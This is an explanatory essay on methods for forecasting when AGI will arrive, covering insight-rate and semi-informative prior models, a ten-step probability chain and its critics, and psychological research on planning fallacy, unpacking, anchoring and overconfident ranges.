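Forecasters can estimate the time to AGI without predicting how long each obstacle will last. If they know how often researchers have made breakthroughs of the size required, they can divide the number still needed by that rate to get a waiting time. They can also pick a year, estimate the probability that researchers will finish each necessary step by then, and multiply those probabilities to get the chance of AGI by that year.

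### Two breakthroughs at two rates

Suppose AGI needs two more breakthroughs. The expected wait is 20 years if they come once a decade on average, and six years if they come once every three years. The table assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random and at a constant average rate.

| | One per decade | One per three years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait for both | 20 years | 6 years |
| Median wait | 17 years | 5 years |
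| 80% interval | 5 to 39 years | 1.6 to 12 years |
| Chance of both within ten years | 26% | 85% |

A forecaster who thinks the two rates equally likely should expect to wait 13 years, the average of 20 and six.

Time that passes without a breakthrough is evidence for the slow rate. Ten years without one are about ten times as likely at the slow rate as at the fast rate. After such a decade, the forecaster should put 91% on the slow rate and expect to wait another 19 years, longer than the original forecast.

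### The Median Group's list of insights

The research organization Median Group built a model of this kind in 2018. Its members listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. In a later version, they described insights as fundamental advances in understanding that let a machine do more without using more resources. They were trying to separate new ideas from growth in computing power.

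Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts describes a Median Group model based on the rate of past discoveries. The model counts discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 neural network design that handles sequences such as text. The Median Group fitted a straight line to the running total of these discoveries since 1945, so the model assumes that they will continue at the same average rate.

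The list cannot show how many insights remain, so the user has to guess what fraction researchers have already found. If we ignore any insights from before 1945, Hanson's extrapolation then gives the wait, using insights instead of distance covered and the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 instead of the last twenty. A guess of 50% gives 81 more years, 90% gives nine, and 10% gives 729.

Because nobody knows the fraction, the model uses a probability distribution for it. Users can draw their own or choose a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. In one simple form, the chance that AGI needs more than k times the insights found so far is k^(−a), and a smaller a means a longer tail. With a = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, there is an 87% chance that researchers have found less than half of the insights AGI needs, and a 25% chance that they have found less than a thousandth.

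The model's dates are very late because of this tail. In Epoch AI's review, the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. Epoch AI filled in some figures there by fitting curves, so the most distant dates are rough. Those dates also depend mostly on the assumed distribution, because eighty years of discoveries cannot show whether AGI needs twice as many insights or a thousand times as many. Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models and gave this one 3%.

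### What counts as an insight

People disagree about what counts as one insight, just as they do about obstacles, but the disagreement doesn't have to affect the forecast. If a forecaster splits every insight into three, the past discovery rate and the number of insights remaining both triple, so the estimated time to AGI stays the same. The forecast goes wrong when the forecaster uses different units for the two counts, for example by counting LSTM-sized advances in the past and then asking how many paradigm shifts AGI still needs.

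The answers in *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, a request for help compiling such a list, differ widely in size. One person called two big advances the backbone of the current boom: reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which calculates how each setting in a neural network affects its errors, and the use of graphics chips for computing. Others named the perceptron (an early neural network), the chess computer Deep Blue, the image classifier AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-2. Someone thought AlphaGo and AlphaZero should count as one.

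Between the perceptron in the late 1950s and GPT-2 in 2019, the list of two advances works out to one about every 30 years, and the combined list of eight to one about every eight years. Someone who expects AGI to need two more "big" advances would therefore estimate a wait of about 60 years from the first list and 15 from the second.

Hindsight distorts the historical list. Compilers look for ideas that led to today's systems, so they leave out ideas that seemed equally promising at the time but led nowhere. A researcher who now says that AGI needs two breakthroughs does not yet know which ideas will succeed, and may be counting dead ends. The list may also omit recent ideas whose importance nobody has yet recognised, which would make the latest rate of discovery look too low. *More Insight Timelines*, a short proposal to extend the method to other fields, notes that the Median Group's list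 goes back to China's Han dynasty and that forecasting progress from such lists requires judgement about the relative importance of the ideas.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that AGI will come through a long grind, and that people will find no key insights when they look back. Karpathy's "actually making it work" describes work of this sort. A model that counts insights includes no time for such work, except where it slows down the insights themselves.

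### Whether more researchers raise the rate

AI research has far more people and computing power than it had in the 1950s, yet the Median Group fitted a straight line. If that line is a good description, each insight has required more research than the last, and a growing workforce has only kept the rate of insights steady. Epoch AI notes that the straight line, like Hanson's constant pace, could be wrong in either direction.

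For the two breakthroughs that arrive once a decade, quadrupling the number of researchers cuts the expected wait from 20 years to five if the discovery rate rises in proportion, but only to ten if it rises with the square root of the workforce. A count of researchers may also be a poor measure of research effort, because newcomers may be less experienced and more likely to repeat known work, while AI coding tools may let each person test more ideas. The number of new and well-chosen experiments per month would be a better measure, but outsiders have little information about it.

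Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast research effort is growing with how fast AI software is improving. It concludes that the software is probably improving faster, even though researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. This suggests that extra effort still produces substantial improvements. But software efficiency includes many small gains, so a field can become steadily more efficient without finding an essential idea that it lacks.

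### Counting years as failed trials

A forecaster can also drop the list of insights and work from the fact that nobody has built AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year, this person learned only how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI still did not exist. Davidson, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

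He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for estimating an unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Treating each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

The rule has a serious fault. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance that the researchers of 1956 would build AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced this with a first-trial probability of 1/X, where X is a number the forecaster has to choose. In the version he favours, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (X + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

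m ÷ (X + n + m − 1).

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. To choose X, Davidson considered broad groups of comparable technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000. X affected the result more than any other input.

A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Because both were growing quickly, many more trials would occur before 2036. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by that year.

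| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with trials starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these rules, initially giving each definition of a trial 30% of the weight and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition and stressed how subjective they were.

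Those figures date from March 2021. If we count the next five years as failures too, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because fewer years remain. This result doesn't depend on what AI systems became able to do in those five years. Davidson meant the estimate as a starting point to be revised with other evidence, such as a list of the obstacles that researchers have overcome since 2021.

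### When AGI needs several things at once

Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. This greatly lowers the chance of AGI in the early decades but has little effect on the chance by 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the achievements were complete by 2020.

For example, AGI might require one goal with a first-trial probability of 1/100, or two independent goals with 1/50 each. In the first ten years, the chance of success is 9.2% for the single goal and 2.9% for the pair. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success in the next sixteen is 8.9% for the single goal and 9.4% for the pair. The pair's chance is higher by then because researchers may well have already achieved one of the two goals.

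Knowing which goals are complete changes the answer much more. The chance for the next sixteen years is 12.4% if researchers have achieved one of the two goals and 1.5% if they have achieved neither. In this example, an expert who can reliably say which obstacles remain can therefore distinguish between chances that differ by a factor of eight. Davidson deliberately leaves this information out of his method.

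### Ten steps to 2043

The second conversion focuses on the separate requirements. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity.

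Their target was far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. By 2043, AI would have to be doing nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
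| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
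| All ten | 0.4% |

The lowest figure, for running costs, is based on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain.

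Removing the running-cost step would raise the total only to 2.5%, and removing all five steps about derailment would raise it to 1.1%. The result doesn't depend on any single pessimistic number, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a strength. They invited readers to substitute their own figures and predicted that few would get above 10%. Reaching 10% would take a geometric average of 79% per step, compared with their own 58%.

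Much of the table doesn't apply to AGI in the ordinary sense of a system with human cognitive abilities. Such a system needs no robots and could exist in one data centre before anyone could afford to use it widely. The first row is closest to that meaning, and its estimate is 60%.

### How dependence changes the product

Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding, because 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. If a forecaster splits each step in two and still gives every part 80%, the overall chance falls to 1.2%, even though the research obstacles are the same. Each half should have received about 89%, but few people would adjust their figures that precisely.

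Research obstacles are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is in a favourable state, in which each step has a 95% chance of success, and that otherwise each step has a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all ten steps succeed is now 31%, almost three times the earlier figure. Each success makes it more likely that the state is favourable, and so raises the chance that the next step succeeds. The second step has an 83% chance if the first has succeeded, and the tenth has a 94% chance if the previous nine have.

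Multiplying these rising figures gives the right answer, because the chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Dependence can also lower the overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that progress towards AGI would make war and restrictive regulation more likely, so they lowered the probabilities in those rows. But they also assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than at present.

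### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had warned years earlier about what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, a forecaster lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small one. Yudkowsky thought that people don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have succeeded, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

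His example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him at best an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages should usually have better than even odds at the sixth.

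Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this criticism. They admitted that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that their probabilities took the earlier steps into account. This defence does not address the reluctance to use figures close to 100%. Sanders later wrote that forecasts above 60% for the algorithms step were completely reasonable, but that he and his co-author struggled to justify anything near 100%.

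Sanders also argued that the small product came from their uncertainty about each step. This is the weakest part of the defence, because someone who is unsure about ten steps should also be unsure whether those are the right ten. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is mistaken, and the judges' lowest figure of 10% is correct in that case, the overall probability is 1.4%, which is above the limit in the essay's title.

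### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. It could hardly mean a 40% chance that no algorithm of 2043 would produce AGI even with unlimited time and computing power. Sanders explained that the algorithms had to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of both. But the second and third steps also concern learning time and computing cost. An algorithm that passes the first step has already met part of the requirements of the next two, so their probabilities should be high. Christiano was right that the boundaries between the steps were unclear, which makes it easy to count the same difficulty twice.

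They also disagreed about how quickly AI could learn physical skills. Christiano pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years and can operate an unfamiliar machine after tens of hours. Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system at once, and he thought this would cut the time needed at least tenfold. Sanders replied that practice in the real world would be the bottleneck. AlphaZero could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and score the result. Self-driving cars have no such simulator, and despite huge investment they were learning more slowly than human teenagers.

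This is a good reason to expect slow progress in some physical jobs, but it doesn't justify making fast learning a separate requirement for every route to AGI. Christiano described a route on which AI systems first learn to do research, where simulation is easier, and then help to automate physical work. Sanders accepted this as a possible route and said he was open to a higher estimate.

Christiano's most general objection was that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive chips. He compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average by requiring each quantity to exceed its own average. That gives 1 in 32, about 3%, when the true chance for bell-shaped distributions is 50%.

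Sanders answered that the essay multiplied conditional probabilities, and that his unconditional estimates for some steps were far lower. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the steps, but Christiano was questioning whether each step is necessary at all, and they don't correct for including a step that AGI could do without. His objection is weaker for the running-cost step, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did combine the uncertainty about software and hardware, as Christiano acknowledged after reading further. It is stronger for the step on chips and electricity. If running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs relatively little computation, so the world would need fewer new factories.

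Christiano also doubted that the method would have worked well on historical examples, though he said that a good track record would outweigh his doubts. Sanders had finished 15th in a technology forecasting tournament that about 10,000 people signed up for, though most did not stay active. He advised against giving his ranking much weight and attributed his results mostly to common sense, time and luck. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a test that multiplied the probabilities of many steps for a set of past technologies.

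### Dates instead of yes or no

Even a perfect chain for 2043 gives a probability for that year only, so a forecaster who wants a distribution over time has to repeat the exercise for other years. Treating each step as a yes-or-no question also leaves out when it happens, and so how much time remains for the next. Sanders noted that if researchers found the algorithms only in 2038, there would be very little time left to train AI systems for nearly every human job. The 40% for fast learning is therefore an average over early and late discoveries, although the probability would be very different in each case.

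A model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, avoids this problem by working with dates. According to Epoch AI, it uses separate date ranges for sufficient computing power, a project able to pay for it, good enough brain scans, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. The model then runs a simulation to find when the last of the four arrives. It gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100. It treats the four dates as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience.

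If a model simulates the date when each requirement is met, a requirement met slightly after the target year counts as a short delay instead of a failure. Rerunning the simulation without one requirement also shows how much time that requirement adds, which cannot be calculated from a chain of probabilities for a single year.

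## Experiments on how people judge durations and parts

All these methods depend on someone's judgement of a duration or a probability, and psychologists have studied errors in both for half a century. Their participants mostly judged everyday things, such as how long an essay or Christmas shopping would take, or how likely different causes of death were, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to the size of errors in AGI forecasts. The direction of their errors is more informative, but it varies with who is judging and how the question divides the task.

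### The planning fallacy

People tend to predict that their own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have finished. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross first asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. They were also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and more than half of the students finished later than their own worst-case prediction.

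Other groups of students made the same error with smaller tasks.

| Task | Students | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 37 | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 104 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Other tasks planned for the same week | 104 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 78 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
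| One-hour computer assignment | 41 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

The averages in the first four rows leave out anyone who had not finished by the last check, so the real delays were longer. Four of the 37 theses were still unfinished two semesters later. A record of how long past research problems took likewise cannot include the problems that nobody has solved yet.

The students believed their predictions. They were 74% certain they would finish their weekly school work on time, but only about half that percentage did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. When Buehler and colleagues recorded 67 students thinking aloud, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the task, 3% about problems that might arise and 1% about past problems.

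The computer assignment took about an hour of work, yet students finished it almost seven days after receiving it. Nearly all of that time was start delay, when they were doing something else. They mainly misjudged when they would start. An expert who gives only a standalone duration for an obstacle avoids this part of the planning fallacy, but whoever turns that duration into a date has to estimate the start delay and may make the same mistake.

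### Observers and the people who do the work

In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when the 41 students in the bottom row of the table would finish the assignment. These observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw how early the student had finished past assignments, and some saw both.

The observers predicted 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8, so the observers overestimated by slightly more than the students underestimated. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, which only one of the 41 students had done, and the observers were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems.

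An engineer who forecasts her own project on continual learning is like those students. Most people who answer AGI surveys are closer to the observers, because others will do most of the work. The short timelines of some AI company leaders fit the students' pattern, though commercial motives could explain them too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel fits the pattern less well, because its superforecasters, who are pure observers, gave a median date three years earlier than its experts did. But many of those experts work outside the companies building the largest systems, so they may be observers too.

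Recent experience also suggests that outsiders can be too pessimistic about AI. The conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their predicted dates earlier in each round since 2016. A forecaster who pushed their dates even later to correct for the planning fallacy would have adjusted in the wrong direction, at least for those years.

### Naming the parts before estimating the whole

If people underestimate how long tasks take because they overlook steps, reminding them of the steps should help. Kruger and Evans tested this idea, called unpacking, in 2004. In one experiment, they asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy for. Those who made the list gave longer estimates on the whole, according to *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas.

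Hadjichristidis and colleagues suspected that the result depended on which steps people thought of. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor, and 101 others how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. They worded each question the same way for everyone, except that in some versions they named one part of the task and added that there were others.

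| Task | Part named in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a document | None | 8.5 minutes |
| | Adding italics and bold type | 6.2 minutes |
| | Adding special phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Preparing for a date | None | 58 minutes |
| | Taking off the jogging clothes | 74 minutes |
| | Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes |

Naming a quick part shortened the estimate, and naming a slow one seemed to lengthen it. Naming the first step of getting ready led to longer estimates than naming the last. The researchers' explanation is that people imagine the steps after the named one in more detail than the steps before it, and a further experiment with 67 people supported this. A third group of 125 students read versions that named typical steps, such as taking a shower, and their estimates did not differ reliably from those of people who read no list.

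Some of these differences are uncertain. Once the researchers controlled for computer skills, the estimates with phonetic characters were not reliably longer than those with no part named. In the first experiment about the date, only the difference between the early and late steps was reliable. Nobody carried out the tasks, so the experiments show what changes an estimate but not which version produced the most accurate one.

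An interviewer can unintentionally shift an expert's estimate in the same way. Suppose the interviewer asks, "How long will lasting memory take, including storing new facts?" Storing facts may be the easy part. Replacing it in the question with a harder part, such as "deciding which old beliefs to revise", will probably produce a longer estimate for the same obstacle. The same effect may contribute to the gap between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and for occupations.

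Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys, one of which made them unpack a to-do list. They did unpack it, but this did not reduce the planning fallacy. In two preregistered studies, Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Much of the uncertainty about an obstacle comes instead from not knowing something already settled, because a problem may already be easy or hard without anyone knowing which. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, breaking such a problem into parts may not change the estimate.

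*Backward planning*, a paper on predicting completion times, reviews earlier work and notes that unpacking a task works less well when it has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. Most obstacles to AGI meet the last condition. Unpacking might even encourage people to take on too much. Xiao (2025), in a marketing dissertation, argues that dividing a task into detailed subcategories leads to more ambitious planning.

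The experiment most similar to asking forecasters for obstacles had students list reasons they might do badly in an upcoming exam. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that this eliminated both overconfidence and the planning fallacy. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to replicate both effects and failed. One failed replication doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that listing what could go wrong makes a forecast realistic.

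### Estimating each part and adding up

An obstacle-based forecast usually goes further than unpacking, because the expert estimates a separate duration for each part. In three experiments published in 2008, Forsyth and Burt found that people allowed more time for the subtasks in total than for the same task as a whole. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, found that adding up the parts reduced the error when people were likely to underestimate the whole task, but gave too long a total when their estimate of the whole was about right.

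The contributor who proposed forecasting each missing capability separately guessed that this would lengthen most people's timelines. These experiments support that guess but don't show that the longer timelines would be better.

Roy and colleagues found the same gap in people's memories of how long something had taken. They had 381 online participants listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, without telling them the study was about time. Participants then estimated how long each part had lasted and, immediately afterwards, how long the whole session had lasted. They overestimated the news report and the questionnaire, got the song about right and underestimated the session. The typical estimate for the session was 10.9 minutes, compared with an actual 12.1.

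Most participants therefore gave estimates for the three parts that added up to more than their estimate for the whole session, even though the session also included instructions between the parts. They gave these contradictory answers one after another, apparently without noticing. The sum was too high and the estimate of the whole was too low by a similar amount, so neither was clearly better. This fits a wider pattern that Roy and colleagues describe, in which people overestimate the duration of short tasks and underestimate that of long ones. The more finely an interviewer divides the research obstacles, the less time each one takes, and the more likely the sum of the estimates is to be too long.

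Rounding may add to the error. *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (Forsyth and Burt, 2006) reports that estimates cluster on convenient values, and that people overestimated seven of ten short tasks. If an expert believes that each of ten obstacles needs seven months but rounds each estimate up to a year, the total for solving them one after another rises from just under six years to ten. Rounding is probably not the main reason for the gap between the summed estimates and the estimate for the whole, though, because the gap persisted when Forsyth and Burt had people mark a time line instead of naming a figure.

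### Support theory and the two sides of a question

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory in 1994 to explain a similar effect in judgements of probability. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, and s(B) the strength for the alternative B, then

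judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting an event into parts usually makes it seem better supported, so the probabilities people give the parts can sum to more than the probability they give the whole. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes summed to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%, much further from the true figure of about 8%.

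For an AGI forecast, the effect depends on which side of the question the interviewer splits. Suppose an expert feels support of 3 for "some obstacle delays AGI beyond 2040" and 2 for "AGI arrives by 2040". The judged chance of delay is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. If the interviewer divides the delay into problems with memory, problems with planning and anything else, support for delay might rise to 4.5, which makes its chance 69%. If the interviewer instead divides early arrival into larger models, a new method and anything else, support for early arrival might rise to 3, which lowers the chance of delay to 50%. A list of obstacles splits only the delay side, so an interviewer who wants a balanced answer also has to ask how AGI might arrive early.

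Describing an event in more detail can lower the probability people give it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability than death from disease. The list seems to have drawn their attention to a few unusual causes and away from common ones. Listing unusual obstacles to AGI might likewise make people think a long delay is less likely than if they were asked about the delay without a list.

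Unlike the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes, which must sum to the probability of the whole, durations must sum to the total only when the tasks are done one after another. An expert whose total is shorter than the sum of the parts may therefore have made no mistake. In the experiments on summing, the parts all belonged to one person's task, so a sum longer than the total was inconsistent. For a list of research obstacles, an interviewer must know how much of the work can overlap before treating the same pattern as a bias.

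### Long chains and first numbers

Support theory concerns events that can happen in any of several ways. AGI may instead need several things all to happen, and people misjudge these combinations differently. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 review of judgement under uncertainty describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of success was 0.9⁷, or 48%.

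Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring, in which people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. Here, most people start from the 90% chance for a single draw and don't lower it enough for seven draws. Tversky and Kahneman applied this to planning, where a project that must get through many likely steps will seem more certain to succeed than it is. Someone who thinks each of ten obstacles has a 90% chance of being overcome by 2040 may feel fairly confident about all ten, but if the obstacles are independent, the chance is 35%.

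This is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain when they judge it at once, but may underestimate it when they estimate each step's probability and multiply. The same expert could make both errors in one interview if asked both questions.

An anchor can affect an estimate even when it is irrelevant. In the best-known experiment from the 1974 review, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. An interviewer who mentions "six months" or "a decade" before asking about an obstacle supplies a far more plausible anchor than the wheel did. The framing effect in AI surveys may have a similar cause.

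People also anchor on their own earlier estimates. In the song and news experiment, half the participants heard and estimated the news report first. They overestimated it, then gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session than participants who had started with the song. In a follow-up with short films, Roy and colleagues found that when the first film was very short, people tended to overestimate everything after it as well. Telling them the correct length of the first film changed the pattern of error in their later estimates but did not make those estimates more accurate.

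When an interviewer asks for added times in a fixed sequence, the order of the questions therefore changes both each obstacle's true share of the delay, as the arithmetic showed, and the number the expert starts from. Only the first effect cancels out when the added times are summed.

The song was the exception, as participants judged its length accurately whatever they had heard first, perhaps because people often see a song's length on the screen while it plays. If frequent feedback protects against anchoring, forecasts of AGI should be unusually prone to it, since nobody has ever seen an obstacle to AGI overcome and AGI then arrive. But Roy and colleagues note that people seem good at judging which of two tasks is longer, even when they are bad at estimating the length of either. An expert's ranking of the obstacles by how long they will take may therefore deserve more trust than the expert's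 estimates in years.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People who give a range instead of a single number usually make it too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people chose limits meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside them in about 30% of cases. The thesis students' worst-case dates show the same error in estimates of durations.

This error can make the expected date of AGI much too early even if every median is right. In the gaps model behind *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months for feedback loops implies a median of 3 months and a mean of 8. If experts' 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, the distribution has to be wider. The median stays at 3 months, but the mean rises to about 29, so the tail that experts leave out can add more to the mean than everything they include.

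### Causes missing from the list

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people notice when a list is incomplete. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it attributed about 8% of failures to that seventh branch.

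Other people saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it 14%. They assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also assigned too little probability to the missing causes. In a further experiment, people judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch into two.

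The allowance for other gaps in the *AI 2027* forecasts corresponds to that last branch. People in the experiment allowed less than a third of what they should have. If Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months was too small by the same factor, it should have been about 18 months. There is no particular reason to think his list was missing half its branches, but he couldn't have known if it was.

An expert may overlook workarounds and general methods in the same way. The car experiment doesn't show whether overlooked obstacles or overlooked solutions matter more for AGI.

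### Evidence from working projects

Professionals also underestimate how long projects will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently did so for overhauls of electricity-generating equipment. Their best-known case is the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in early 1963. A smaller version opened in 1973, after 16 years instead of about six. Cases like this one are poor evidence of the average error, because politicians seeking approval for a project may state dates they don't believe, and books about planning disasters choose the worst examples.

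Moløkken and Jørgensen's 2003 review of surveys of software projects found that 60% to 80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, by about 30% to 40% on average. That average is close to the smaller overruns among the students. Software teams usually know what they are building and which methods will work, so the time needed to solve an open research problem should be harder to predict.

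Splitting a project into parts has a mixed record here too. Roy and colleagues list Jørgensen's 2004 study of software effort among those that found no benefit. He recorded the discussions of seven teams, each of which estimated one project as a whole and another by adding up its activities. Estimates of the whole seemed to be accurate only when the team could recall a very similar project it had completed. Jørgensen recommended adding up the activities when the team could not recall one. No team has a completed AGI project to recall, so this modestly supports working from a list of obstacles.

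### Correction by reference class

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy was the outside view. The forecaster sets the plan aside, finds a reference class of similar past projects and starts from how long those took. If a typical project in the class took 50% longer than planned, the forecast for a two-year plan would be three years.

Thinking about the past is not enough by itself to make predictions realistic. Buehler and colleagues gave the one-hour computer assignment to two more groups besides the 41 students in the table. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. They said about a day before, but still predicted they would finish this assignment earlier than that. The other group recalled the same thing and also described how this assignment might end up finishing at their usual time.

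| | No reminder | Recalled past work | Connected it to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average error, early or late | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Connecting the past to the present removed the optimism, because overestimates and underestimates now balanced, but the typical prediction was as far off as before. This helps someone who averages many forecasts much more than someone who has to rely on one. Students would have been too pessimistic if they had simply predicted their usual finishing time, because they finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did.

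Evidence from large projects is more encouraging. *Backward planning* reports that correcting estimates by reference class has reduced overruns in major construction projects, but says the method suits only the rare cases where a clear reference class exists. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay that recommends the outside view with few reservations, also limits it to projects broadly similar to earlier ones.

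There is no agreed reference class for AGI. Someone who sees lasting memory as an engineering project like AlphaGo will start from an estimate of about two years, while someone who compares it with hierarchical planning, where papers date back to the early 1990s, will start from more than thirty. Davidson's tenfold range for the first-trial probability of AGI reflects the same difficulty.

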